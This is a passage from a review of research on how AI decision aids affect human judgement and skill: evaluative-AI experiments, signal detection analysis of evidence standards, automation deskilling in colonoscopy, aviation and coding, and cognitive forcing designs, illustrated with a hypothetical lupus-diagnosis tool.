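The proposal includes principles for any such ranking. For example, new evidence for a disease should never lower its rank, and two diseases with identical evidence should rank equally. Several existing methods satisfy both. It's unclear whether small changes in the weights could still overturn their rankings, which matters because someone has to choose many of those weights.

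Yin and colleagues haven't tested the idea on users, and I would expect the ranking to cause trouble.

Yin and colleagues don't intend their ranked list as a final decision, but a busy clinician could easily treat the first entry as one. Miller himself warned that people may fixate on the most likely option when a tool shows them probabilities.

### Whether it improves decisions

Le and colleagues tested weight of evidence on 302 people recruited online. Participants saw six facts about each of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, and estimated how likely it was that the price was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence with the answer hidden. The third, the evaluative group, saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges, with no answer.

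The Brier score in the table is the average squared gap between the probability a person gave and what turned out to be true, so lower is better.

| Measure | AI's answer with evidence | Evidence for a hidden answer | Evidence on every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

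The evaluative group made significantly better estimates than either of the other groups. But the researchers had picked the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that makes people agree with the AI less. Compared with recommendations, evidence on every option reduced agreement with the AI's wrong answers by 20.6 percentage points and with its right answers by 6.6. If the AI had been right 80% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the evaluative design would have made them miss about 5.3 right answers in every 100 estimates and avoid at most 4.1 wrong ones. The advantage would disappear once the AI was right about 76% of the time.

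In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing. The evaluative group, who saw evidence on every option, used it more than the other groups did, and some noticed when two price ranges had similar support. They were also vulnerable to what Le and colleagues call deceptive evidence. For one house, all the evidence for "medium" was positive and there was strong evidence against "high". Everyone in the evaluative group chose medium, but the right answer was high. People can still over-rely on the evidence when there is no recommendation.

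An independent test, by contrast, found no sign of a benefit from evaluative AI. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The AI was right about 15 of the 20 people in the pool, close to the accuracy at which Le and colleagues' advantage would disappear. Participants in the evaluative group could click to see the evidence for and against a high income. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people working alone and 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation. Answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25. The differences between groups could have been due to chance, so the study doesn't show that evaluative AI made estimates worse.

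Only 63% of the evaluative group opened the evidence in every round. When participants described how they had decided, those working alone mentioned an average of 3.1 of the strangers' characteristics, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative group. Kornowicz suspects that people with AI support let it do some of their thinking. The question also had only two possible answers, which is when evidence on each option adds least.

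### How much evidence people require

Two clinicians can be equally accurate but make very different mistakes. Signal detection theory separately measures how well a person can distinguish two situations and how much evidence they need before saying yes. It uses the hit rate H, here the share of lupus patients whom the clinician diagnoses with lupus, and the false alarm rate F, the share of patients without lupus who get the same diagnosis.

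sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion to a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means the person requires more evidence. Suppose each clinician sees 100 patients with lupus and 100 without.

| Result | Cautious clinician | Less cautious clinician |
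|---|---|---|
| Lupus patients diagnosed with lupus | 50 | 84 |
| Other patients diagnosed with lupus | 16 | 50 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1 | 1 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Patients diagnosed correctly | 134 of 200 | 134 of 200 |

An accuracy score can't tell these clinicians apart, though the cautious one misses 50 cases of lupus and the other misses 16.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures to compare recommendations with evidence. Their 290 UK-based participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, which included misleading ones. The AI's help came from prepared GPT-4 output that was right 70% of the time. Everyone did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or with one of four kinds of help.

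Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the five groups, but the criterion did. The estimated baseline criterion, for people working alone, was 1.16.

| Kind of help | Change in criterion from working alone |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
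| Evidence and uncertainty, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Those given a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their criterion between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, while those given only evidence or no AI did not. Sensitivity improved in every group, most of all among people given only evidence.

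The non-significant change doesn't establish that showing evidence alone had no effect. Given the standard error of 0.06, the true shift could plausibly be as large as −0.21, about the same as for a recommendation. The contrast with explained recommendations is much clearer, and it adds to earlier evidence that explanations can make people more willing to accept an answer.

The shift, which Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias", may not have done any harm. A criterion of 1.16 is very cautious. Someone with that criterion and a sensitivity of 1 would spot about 25% of the themes that were there and wrongly report 5% of those that weren't. Lowering the criterion by 0.34 would raise these figures to about 37% and 9%. If half the puzzles had a theme, the person's accuracy would rise from 60% to 64%.

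The screen layout lowered people's standard of evidence without anyone deciding that it should. As with the clinic's threshold for raising lupus, whether a lower standard is good depends on the consequences of each kind of error. In Benk and Miller's motivating example, a forensic analyst is looking for suspects, and a false alarm could mean accusing an innocent person. A very cautious clinician, by contrast, might do better with a lower standard.

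Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible. Their evidence is that people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion did not differ. These people were members of the public who were better at word puzzles, which don't involve the years of training or the professional accountability of medicine. Benk and Miller list expert populations as future work. A 2026 study of skin diagnosis found that the benefits and risks of AI explanations depend on expertise (HospiMedica, *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, 2026). Its lead author, Orson Xu, said that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner" (MIT, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*). Experiments on lay people can show that a display can shift judgement, but they're a poor guide to how far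 it would shift a specialist's.

### Recommendations in an emergency

Doctors treating badly injured children have little time to explore hypotheses, so they fall outside the limits Miller set for evaluative AI. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested what helps these doctors. Thirty-five surgeons, physicians and other clinicians from six American health systems listened to 12 simulated cases and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A countdown gave them 30 seconds after each recorded report ended.

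In some cases, they had no AI support. In others, a display summarised the patient's information as it came in and highlighted anything abnormal. In the rest, the same display added a recommendation at the end of the report, and a quarter of these recommendations were wrong.

With information and a recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high as with no support. With information alone they were 1.26 times as high, which could have been chance. The difference between those two conditions wasn't significant either, so these results don't establish that adding a recommendation works better than giving information alone.

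The recommendation may not explain all of the improvement. In about a third of the decisions where one was due, the clinician answered and moved on before it appeared. Correct recommendations led clinicians to replace a wrong answer with the right one in only 15 of 306 decisions, and wrong recommendations led them to switch to a wrong answer in 2 of 102. Accuracy was also about the same whether the recommendation was right or wrong, which would be odd if its content was helping. Some clinicians said that a recommendation they disagreed with made them stop and think.

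Mastrianni and colleagues had considered a layout that separated the evidence for an intervention from the evidence against it, but several of the doctors they interviewed preferred one that highlighted abnormalities and changes over time, so the information display wasn't quite evaluative AI. Eighteen participants considered the recommendations and twelve ignored them. One surgeon objected that many of these decisions "are based on values and not data", and a trainee feared going against the AI in a real emergency. Participants had fewer concerns about the information alone, though some noted that it could emphasise the wrong things.

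### Comparing judgements in a clinic

The closest look at real clinical use is a Norwegian study, *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026). The researchers spent 18 months following a team building software to predict cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from three-minute videos of infants. Three clinicians tried the software on nine infants. The hospital allowed them to see each prediction only after they had decided on treatment.

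When the developers asked the clinicians what explanations they wanted, the clinicians couldn't say. So the developers showed them only a percentage and waited for questions. The software estimated the second infant's risk at 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them, Hanne, asked to see what the model had detected in the video.

The developers then watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying a ten-second clip until they all saw the same thing. This gave the developers the idea for a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch of video. With the third infant, Hanne and a colleague went straight to the last 30 seconds, where the predicted risk was higher. They saw a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means nothing on its own. The developers had expected the clinicians to want technical explanations of the model, and were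 surprised that the graph was enough.

The eighth infant was the real test, because the software predicted a 76% risk of cerebral palsy and the clinicians thought the risk was low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, which didn't go very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to watch the child more closely.

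This system gave a prediction, so it breaks the rule that Prudence never gives an answer. It still kept the clinicians in charge, because they had made up their own minds first and could check the software's judgement using a skill they already had. The study can't show whether their decisions improved, because it covered nine infants and reported what the clinicians did and trusted, with no later diagnosis to show who was right about the eighth infant.

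### The cost in time and effort

In Benk and Miller's experiment, people with evidence alone took longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people with a plain recommendation. Kornowicz found a smaller gap, of 51.7 seconds compared with 41.2. Le and colleagues found no gap, and every group took about 18 minutes in total. The emergency study also found no difference, but its recorded reports and countdown meant that times could vary little.

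If a clinician normally spends two minutes considering a suggested diagnosis, an increase like the one in the word puzzles would add about 40 minutes to a day with 30 patients. The two experiments that found a delay did not find an improvement in accuracy. A hospital would need some other reason to accept the delay, such as keeping clinicians' standards of evidence steady or making sure they keep using their skills.

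Kornowicz's participants reported similar mental effort in all five groups, even though some groups took longer. But each participant made only four estimates, and Miller expects evaluative AI to demand more work, which people generally prefer to avoid. He thinks designers may have to accept this if they want better decisions.

One of the variations he lists would take much less time. The clinician reaches a diagnosis alone, and the software intervenes only if its diagnosis strongly conflicts with the clinician's. If that happened with three patients out of 30, the extra time would fall from 40 minutes to about four. The clinician would still see a recommendation in those three cases, but would already have their own diagnosis to compare it with.

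## How automation wears away skill, and what studies have found

A clinician who diagnoses 30 patients a day before looking at the software's suggestions practices diagnosis 30 times. Starting from the suggestions gives the clinician less practice, and the difference could be thousands of diagnoses over a year. Whether this matters depends on how fast the skill fades without practice and on whether the clinician will need it again.

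### The ironies of automation

In "Ironies of Automation", a paper on the control of industrial plants, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that people who oversee machines still need their old skills. Designers automate a plant partly because they regard its operators as unreliable, yet they keep an operator to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the plant and mental skill to work out what has gone wrong, but the operator gets little practice at either while the automation works well.

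Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so an operator with 20 years' experience who has spent the last five watching a screen may perform like a beginner. An experienced operator can move a plant's output to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while an inexperienced operator makes it swing above and below the target.

Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) points out that an operator may have to take over a malfunctioning plant at short notice, without knowing what led up to the fault. The job may therefore demand more skill than it did before automation. Greater reliability makes the problem worse, because an operator whose system fails once in ten years gets only one real chance to practise in that time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training.

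The lupus software would put the clinician in a similar position. If it handles ordinary patients well, the clinician has to think hard only about the unusual ones, but people learn to recognize unusual cases by seeing many ordinary ones. The clinician is worse off than the plant operator in one respect, because the operator usually gets an alarm when it is time to take over, while the clinician's screen may show no sign that the suggested diagnosis is wrong. But a clinician whose software has crashed often has time to order a test or ask a colleague, while a pilot whose autopilot has failed must act immediately.

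### Three kinds of loss

"Deskilling" can refer to several changes, and a study that detects one of them may miss the others.

| What goes wrong | In the lupus case | What a study has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a skill | A clinician who could once recognise lupus no longer can | The same clinician's unassisted accuracy before and after |
| Failure to acquire a skill | A junior doctor who trained with the software never learns to recognise lupus | Unassisted accuracy, compared with doctors who trained without it |
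| Loss of the sense of when to doubt | A clinician gets as many cases right as before, but feels just as sure of the wrong ones | Confidence in each diagnosis, compared with whether it was right |

Buijsman and colleagues use the term "metacognitive deskilling" for falling confidence in one's unaided judgement. They cite research in which doctors became less confident in their ability to diagnose after relying on AI. Lower confidence would be an improvement in a doctor who had been overconfident. The harm occurs when confidence stops matching accuracy, because the doctor then can't tell which cases need a second look.

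Some of the other evidence they cite can't distinguish between these changes. Auditors who had mostly worked with audit support systems were worse at audit tasks than equally experienced auditors who hadn't. They may have lost the skill or never had it, and firms that rely on such systems may also hire different people. In another study, financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to work without it, but this was their own impression and wasn't tested.

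Buijsman and colleagues also describe students who used an AI tool to write good feedback on each other's work, then did significantly worse once they lost it. The drop shows that the tool helped, but almost anyone does worse after losing a useful tool. To find out whether the tool stopped the students from learning, researchers would have to compare them with students who had never used it.

### What would prove deskilling

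Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, build this comparison into a definition. Their "skilling effect" is people's unassisted performance after a period of assistance, minus what their performance would have been at the same time if they had never had any assistance:

skilling effect = average of [ Y(1, 1, …, 1, 0) − Y(0, 0, …, 0, 0) ]

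Y is the outcome of a person's latest decision, such as 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. The numbers in brackets record whether the person had assistance (1) or not (0) for each decision up to that point. A negative skilling effect suggests deskilling, and a positive one suggests that people learned from the tool.

Suppose a group of clinicians diagnose 75% of cases correctly before they get the lupus software. A year later, with the software off, they get 72% right. A before-and-after comparison shows a loss of 3 points. But comparable clinicians who never had the software improve from 75% to 78% over the same year through practice. The skilling effect is therefore 72 − 78 = −6 points. On average, the software's users lose 3 points of skill and miss another 3 that they would have gained.

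A before-and-after comparison can even show a gain when the skilling effect is negative. If the clinicians had reached 76% without the software, they would seem to have gained one percentage point, but the skilling effect would still be −2.

Nobody can observe the same clinician both with and without a year of assistance, so a study needs a comparison group, preferably one chosen at random. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people always have assistance, some never do, some start on different dates and some stop on different dates. Researchers could then compare the four groups on the same day. The figures below for the middle two groups are also invented.

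| Group of clinicians | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Never had the software | 78% |
| Get it for the first time today | 85% |
| Have had it all year and still do | 88% |
| Had it all year but not today | 72% |

Assistance raises accuracy by 7 points on the first day, and getting used to it adds another 3. A trial that compared only clinicians who always had the software with those who never did would show a gain of 10 points and miss the skilling effect of −6. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

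A negative skilling effect isn't necessarily a reason to reject a tool. In this example, the software would have to be off in more than five of every eight cases before its users did worse on average than clinicians who had never had it. However, this calculation treats the cases without software as being of ordinary difficulty, and Bainbridge argued that people often have to take over when things are unusually difficult.

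A negative effect also doesn't prove by itself that anyone has lost a skill. The clinicians might just be used to waiting for the suggestion, and might return to 78% after a few days without it. Testing them again a week and a month later would help distinguish a lapse of attention from a lasting loss. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, note that early studies of AI haven't established a persistent decline after people lose its assistance.

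The most convincing study would therefore assign people at random, include a group that never had assistance, test everyone unassisted on equally hard cases, and repeat the test later. None of the studies below does all of this.

### Pilots and accountants

Airline pilots have worked with autopilots for decades. Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 of them to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying was mostly sound, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review of evidence on both sides, call aviation research the best-established template for how automation affects skill.

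In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) reported a less reassuring result for hand-flying: airline pilots with less recent practice flew a landing approach less precisely. The two results may be compatible, because a pilot can fly safely by hand and still have lost some precision. Neither study followed comparable pilots who had spent the same years without automation, so neither measured automation's own effect on skill. For the lupus software, pilots' trouble with mental tasks is the more worrying result, since diagnosis is almost entirely mental work.

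A study of accountants came closer to Bainbridge's scenario, because their employer took away their automated software. Information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues published the study in 2018. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that the accountants had used the software, which did not involve AI, for more than a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks without it.

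This is good evidence that people can lose working knowledge that they and their employer assumed they still had. But without a comparison group, it doesn't show how much of the loss automation caused. Accountants who had spent ten years on other duties would probably have forgotten the same tasks.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most widely discussed evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. A doctor's detection rate is the proportion of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI can help by marking suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

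*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. In the three months before, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients.

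The study was part of a randomised trial, which can make this result sound stronger than it is. After the centres had installed the AI, the system switched itself on for some days and off for others, so the date of a patient's examination determined whether AI was used. AI days can therefore be compared with other days in the second period. But every doctor began using AI, and neither who started nor when was decided at random. The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is a before-and-after comparison with no group of doctors who never used AI. It corresponds to the −3 in the worked example, so the skilling effect could be larger, smaller or zero.

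The centres became busier between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so they had room to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that heavier workloads could have lowered detection by leaving doctors more tired or hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped to test this.

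The mix of patients changed too. More of them were men, who have more adenomas, but the median age fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas are much more common in older people. Adjusting for sex and age barely altered the result, but it couldn't account for differences that nobody recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

Some of the study's other results are hard to reconcile with a simple loss of skill:

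- With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is below the 28.4% they had managed without it before. The difference was not significant after adjustment. A change in patients or workload could explain why both kinds of day had lower rates than before.
- The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). Critics cited by Margondai and colleagues think this counts against genuine skill loss. But advanced adenomas are often larger, so doctors could still be finding them while missing small ones.
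- Detection fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. Some of that could be regression to the mean, where unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer, Buijsman and colleagues (2025) propose a similar explanation, which they call skill reallocation. When AI reliably spots growths, doctors may spend less effort watching for them and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They argue that this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

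That is a plausible account of the doctors' behaviour, but if a doctor working without AI misses an adenoma, it stays in the patient's bowel whether the doctor has lost the skill or stopped using it. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy, because a reminder to look carefully might correct a habit, but a lost skill needs retraining.

Budzyń and two co-authors replied to the letters by calling their work "hypothesis-generating," which seems right, and asking for rigorous trials.

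### Other studies of colonoscopy

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the proportion of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

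| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting level. The inexperienced doctors appear to have kept over half of their gain, but almost all of that disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate.

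These results are reassuring, but they don't rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice in the last phase than in the first, which might have improved their detection even without AI. If so, an unchanged rate could hide a negative skilling effect, as in the worked example. The study also didn't count growths smaller than 5 mm, which are easier to miss.

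Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their findings differ from the Polish ones because of timing. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians stopped using it altogether before the final phase. Any harm might fade after doctors stop using AI.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a single-centre study, makes that explanation less convincing. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so examinations with and without it ran side by side for three years, and detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving without AI, and the others showed no significant change. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies and was not randomised. Like the Norwegian study, it can't show how much the doctors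 would have improved if they had never used AI.

The Polish study also raised a doubt about earlier trials that found a benefit from AI. If using AI makes doctors worse on days without it, a trial that compares the two kinds of days will exaggerate how much AI helps. In the Polish data, results on AI days were 2.9 points better than on non-AI days after AI was introduced, but 3.1 points worse than before it was introduced.

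A much larger American study avoids this problem. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that 42 randomly chosen veterans' facilities received AI and 97 did not. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The study gave the comparison doctors no AI that could have weakened their skills, so deskilling can't explain the gap of almost five points. The study did not measure how well doctors with AI would do without it, and Jason Dominitz, its first author, says that deskilling remains an open question.

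*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The evidence from colonoscopy consists of one worrying result with many possible causes and two later null results that could have missed a moderate loss of skill.

### Learning less, or learning the wrong thing

Randomised experiments provide firmer evidence that automation can keep people from learning a skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers at Anthropic, asked 52 software engineers to do a basic coding task and then take a quiz on what they had learned. Everyone could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. Lenharo reports that the engineers with AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. They did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, a skill they would need to check an AI's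 work.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that AI did not save the engineers a significant amount of time either, and that those without AI scored 0.738 standard deviations higher on average. If scores followed a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen engineer without AI would outscore one with it about 70% of the time. The trial was small, so the true gap could plausibly be from about 4 to 30 points.

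The engineers took the quiz soon after the task, so it can't show what either group remembered months later. It also can't show that anyone lost a skill they already had. In effect, it measured only the missed improvement described in the worked example, not the decline.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) also cites a ten-week experiment in which 32 undergraduates learned React, a tool for building websites. Those who relied more on AI gained less skill. This correlation is weaker evidence than the trial, because students who were already struggling may have used AI more often.

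People can also learn a machine's mistakes. In Vicente and Matute's 2023 experiment with medical images, an AI consistently misclassified a certain kind of image, and people who had used it kept making the same error after they stopped using it. The study comes close to measuring a skilling effect because it included a group that worked without AI. But the participants were not doctors and the task was new to them, so they had no skill to lose. The experiment was also too short to show how long the error would last outside the laboratory.

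This error would be hard to detect in practice, because a clinician who has learned to look for the wrong kind of rash would feel as capable as before.

### People who kept their gains

The best evidence against a general deskilling effect comes from customer service. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 agents who answered customers by text chat. An AI assistant suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. According to *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), the assistant raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 14% overall and 34% among novices.

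The AI assistant sometimes stopped working, which let the researchers measure how agents performed without it. During these outages, agents who had been using the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced. The gains were greater among agents who had used it for longer and among those who had followed its suggestions more closely. If the suggestions had only replaced the agents' own thinking, the agents who followed them most closely should have done worst without them.

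Like the Polish study, this one observed unassisted work by people doing their normal jobs. The agents started using the AI at different times, so the researchers could also compare them with colleagues who didn't yet have it, a comparison the Polish study lacks. However, working through a short outage is different from working for a year without help, and an agent can handle a chat quickly without understanding the customer's problem. Agents could have become faster by remembering a few dozen good phrases, which would be a real skill in customer service but wouldn't be enough for a clinician to diagnose lupus.

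Professional players of the board game Go seem to have learned from AI how to make better decisions without its help. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Players made better decisions and tried more new moves after the AI program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. They can't consult AI during a tournament, so these games measure unassisted performance. The study had no comparison group of professionals who avoided AI, but the timing suggests that studying AI helped.

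*The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* lists a randomised trial in which an AI code generator helped novices aged 10 to 17 to complete and retain more, without harming their later work by hand. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. Pupils usually learn and practise arithmetic by hand as well, so these reviews don't show what would happen if calculators replaced the lessons. Margondai and colleagues hypothesise that generative AI might have a different effect because it can take over the reasoning as well as the calculation.

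### What could explain both sets of results

Experience alone can't explain why the results differ. The idea that AI teaches novices and makes experts complacent fits the call centre and perhaps the Polish doctors, but not the software engineers, who were learning something new and learned less with AI.

A better explanation is how much of the task people still do themselves. The Go players studied with AI and then played whole games without it. The customer-service agents had to read each suggestion, decide whether it suited the customer and carry on the conversation. In the software trial, engineers who delegated the coding to the AI had the lowest scores. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored above 65%, which is close to the average without AI. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts might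 have learned more anyway.

People also pick up what a tool repeatedly shows them, whether or not it's right. Call centre workers picked up good habits from an AI that had learned from the conversations of the company's best agents, while people in Vicente and Matute's experiment copied an error from a biased AI. This could also explain why the Norwegian trainees found more growths with AI but showed no clear improvement afterwards, since a box on the screen marks where a growth is but doesn't show a doctor how to search for the next one.

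Feedback may also matter. A Go player who makes bad moves loses games, and an agent who gives a bad answer hears from the customer. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out that day, and may never find out. People in that position could get worse without noticing. None of these studies varied the feedback, so this remains a guess.

These explanations lead to different predictions about the lupus software. If practice matters more, clinicians who reach their own diagnosis before seeing the software's suggestion should keep their skill. If imitation matters more, they could still learn the software's mistakes by reading its answer after every case. A trial could test this by adding a consistent error to the software's suggestions in simulated cases, then checking whether the clinicians repeat the error when they later work without the software.

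## Designs that keep the decision-maker thinking and practised

The lupus software could hide its suggestion until the clinician had entered their own diagnosis. That would be a small change to the program, but it would take up the clinician's time, and people tend to dislike software that works this way.

### Thinking before the answer appears

Hiding the suggestion is an example of a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick, habitual judgement and makes people reason about the decision in front of them. Doctors already had others, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried forcing functions with AI support. They suspected that people rarely examine each suggestion and its explanation, and instead follow the AI based on a general idea of how good it is.

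In an online experiment, 199 people saw pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. One group worked alone. Two groups saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also saw a confidence figure when the AI's confidence was low. The other three groups each had a forcing design.

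| Design | In the experiment | In the lupus case |
|---|---|---|
| Update | People decided alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own | The clinician enters a diagnosis before the software shows one |
| Wait | The AI's answer appeared after 30 seconds | The clinician has the record to themselves for half a minute |
| On demand | People had to click a button to see the AI's answer | The clinician clicks "suggest a diagnosis" |

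The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately, but participants still accepted some wrong suggestions for meals they would have got right alone. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. A hospital that chose its software based on clinicians' preferences could easily end up with the version that made them think least.

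The benefit was greater for people with a high "need for cognition", meaning they are motivated to think hard. So forcing may help least the people most inclined to rely on the software instead of thinking for themselves.

The three designs would also give a clinician different amounts of practice. A clinician can spend the 30-second wait checking messages, or click the button as soon as the record opens. (The wait would also add 15 minutes to a day with 30 patients.) Only the update design requires the clinician to make a diagnosis every time. It also records that first diagnosis, which a hospital needs to measure over-reliance and under-reliance. But Buçinca and colleagues measured decisions with the AI available, so their experiment doesn't show that any of these designs preserves skill.

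Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. The study's three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had more success with AI that drafts documents. Such AI often shows users the steps it plans to follow, and they may approve a plausible plan without much thought. In the experiment, 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before reviewing the draft, some had to look for hidden assumptions in the plan, others had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third group did both.

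Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental load. Doing both exercises seemed no better and possibly worse. Participants thought the what-if exercise was more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a design by its ratings. The lupus software could show a similar question, such as what the clinician is taking for granted in accepting the diagnosis. The clinician might answer that they are assuming the antibody result belongs to this patient.

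Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, hopes that prompts like these could teach people to reason better, because skills taught in critical thinking courses often fail to carry over to the task at hand. The prompts might do this, or people might stop asking themselves the question once the prompts no longer appear. To find out, researchers would have to remove the prompts and keep testing people's reasoning.

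### Giving help in smaller doses

A designer can also give people part of an answer and leave the rest to them. In the best-known test of this, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two AI tutors in mathematics lessons, both built on GPT-4, now an old model. One supplied answers, as an ordinary chatbot would. The other had instructions designed to protect learning and encouraged students to work on the problem.

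According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The students had four 90-minute sessions, and a control group practised with only textbooks and notes. All the students later took an exam without AI.

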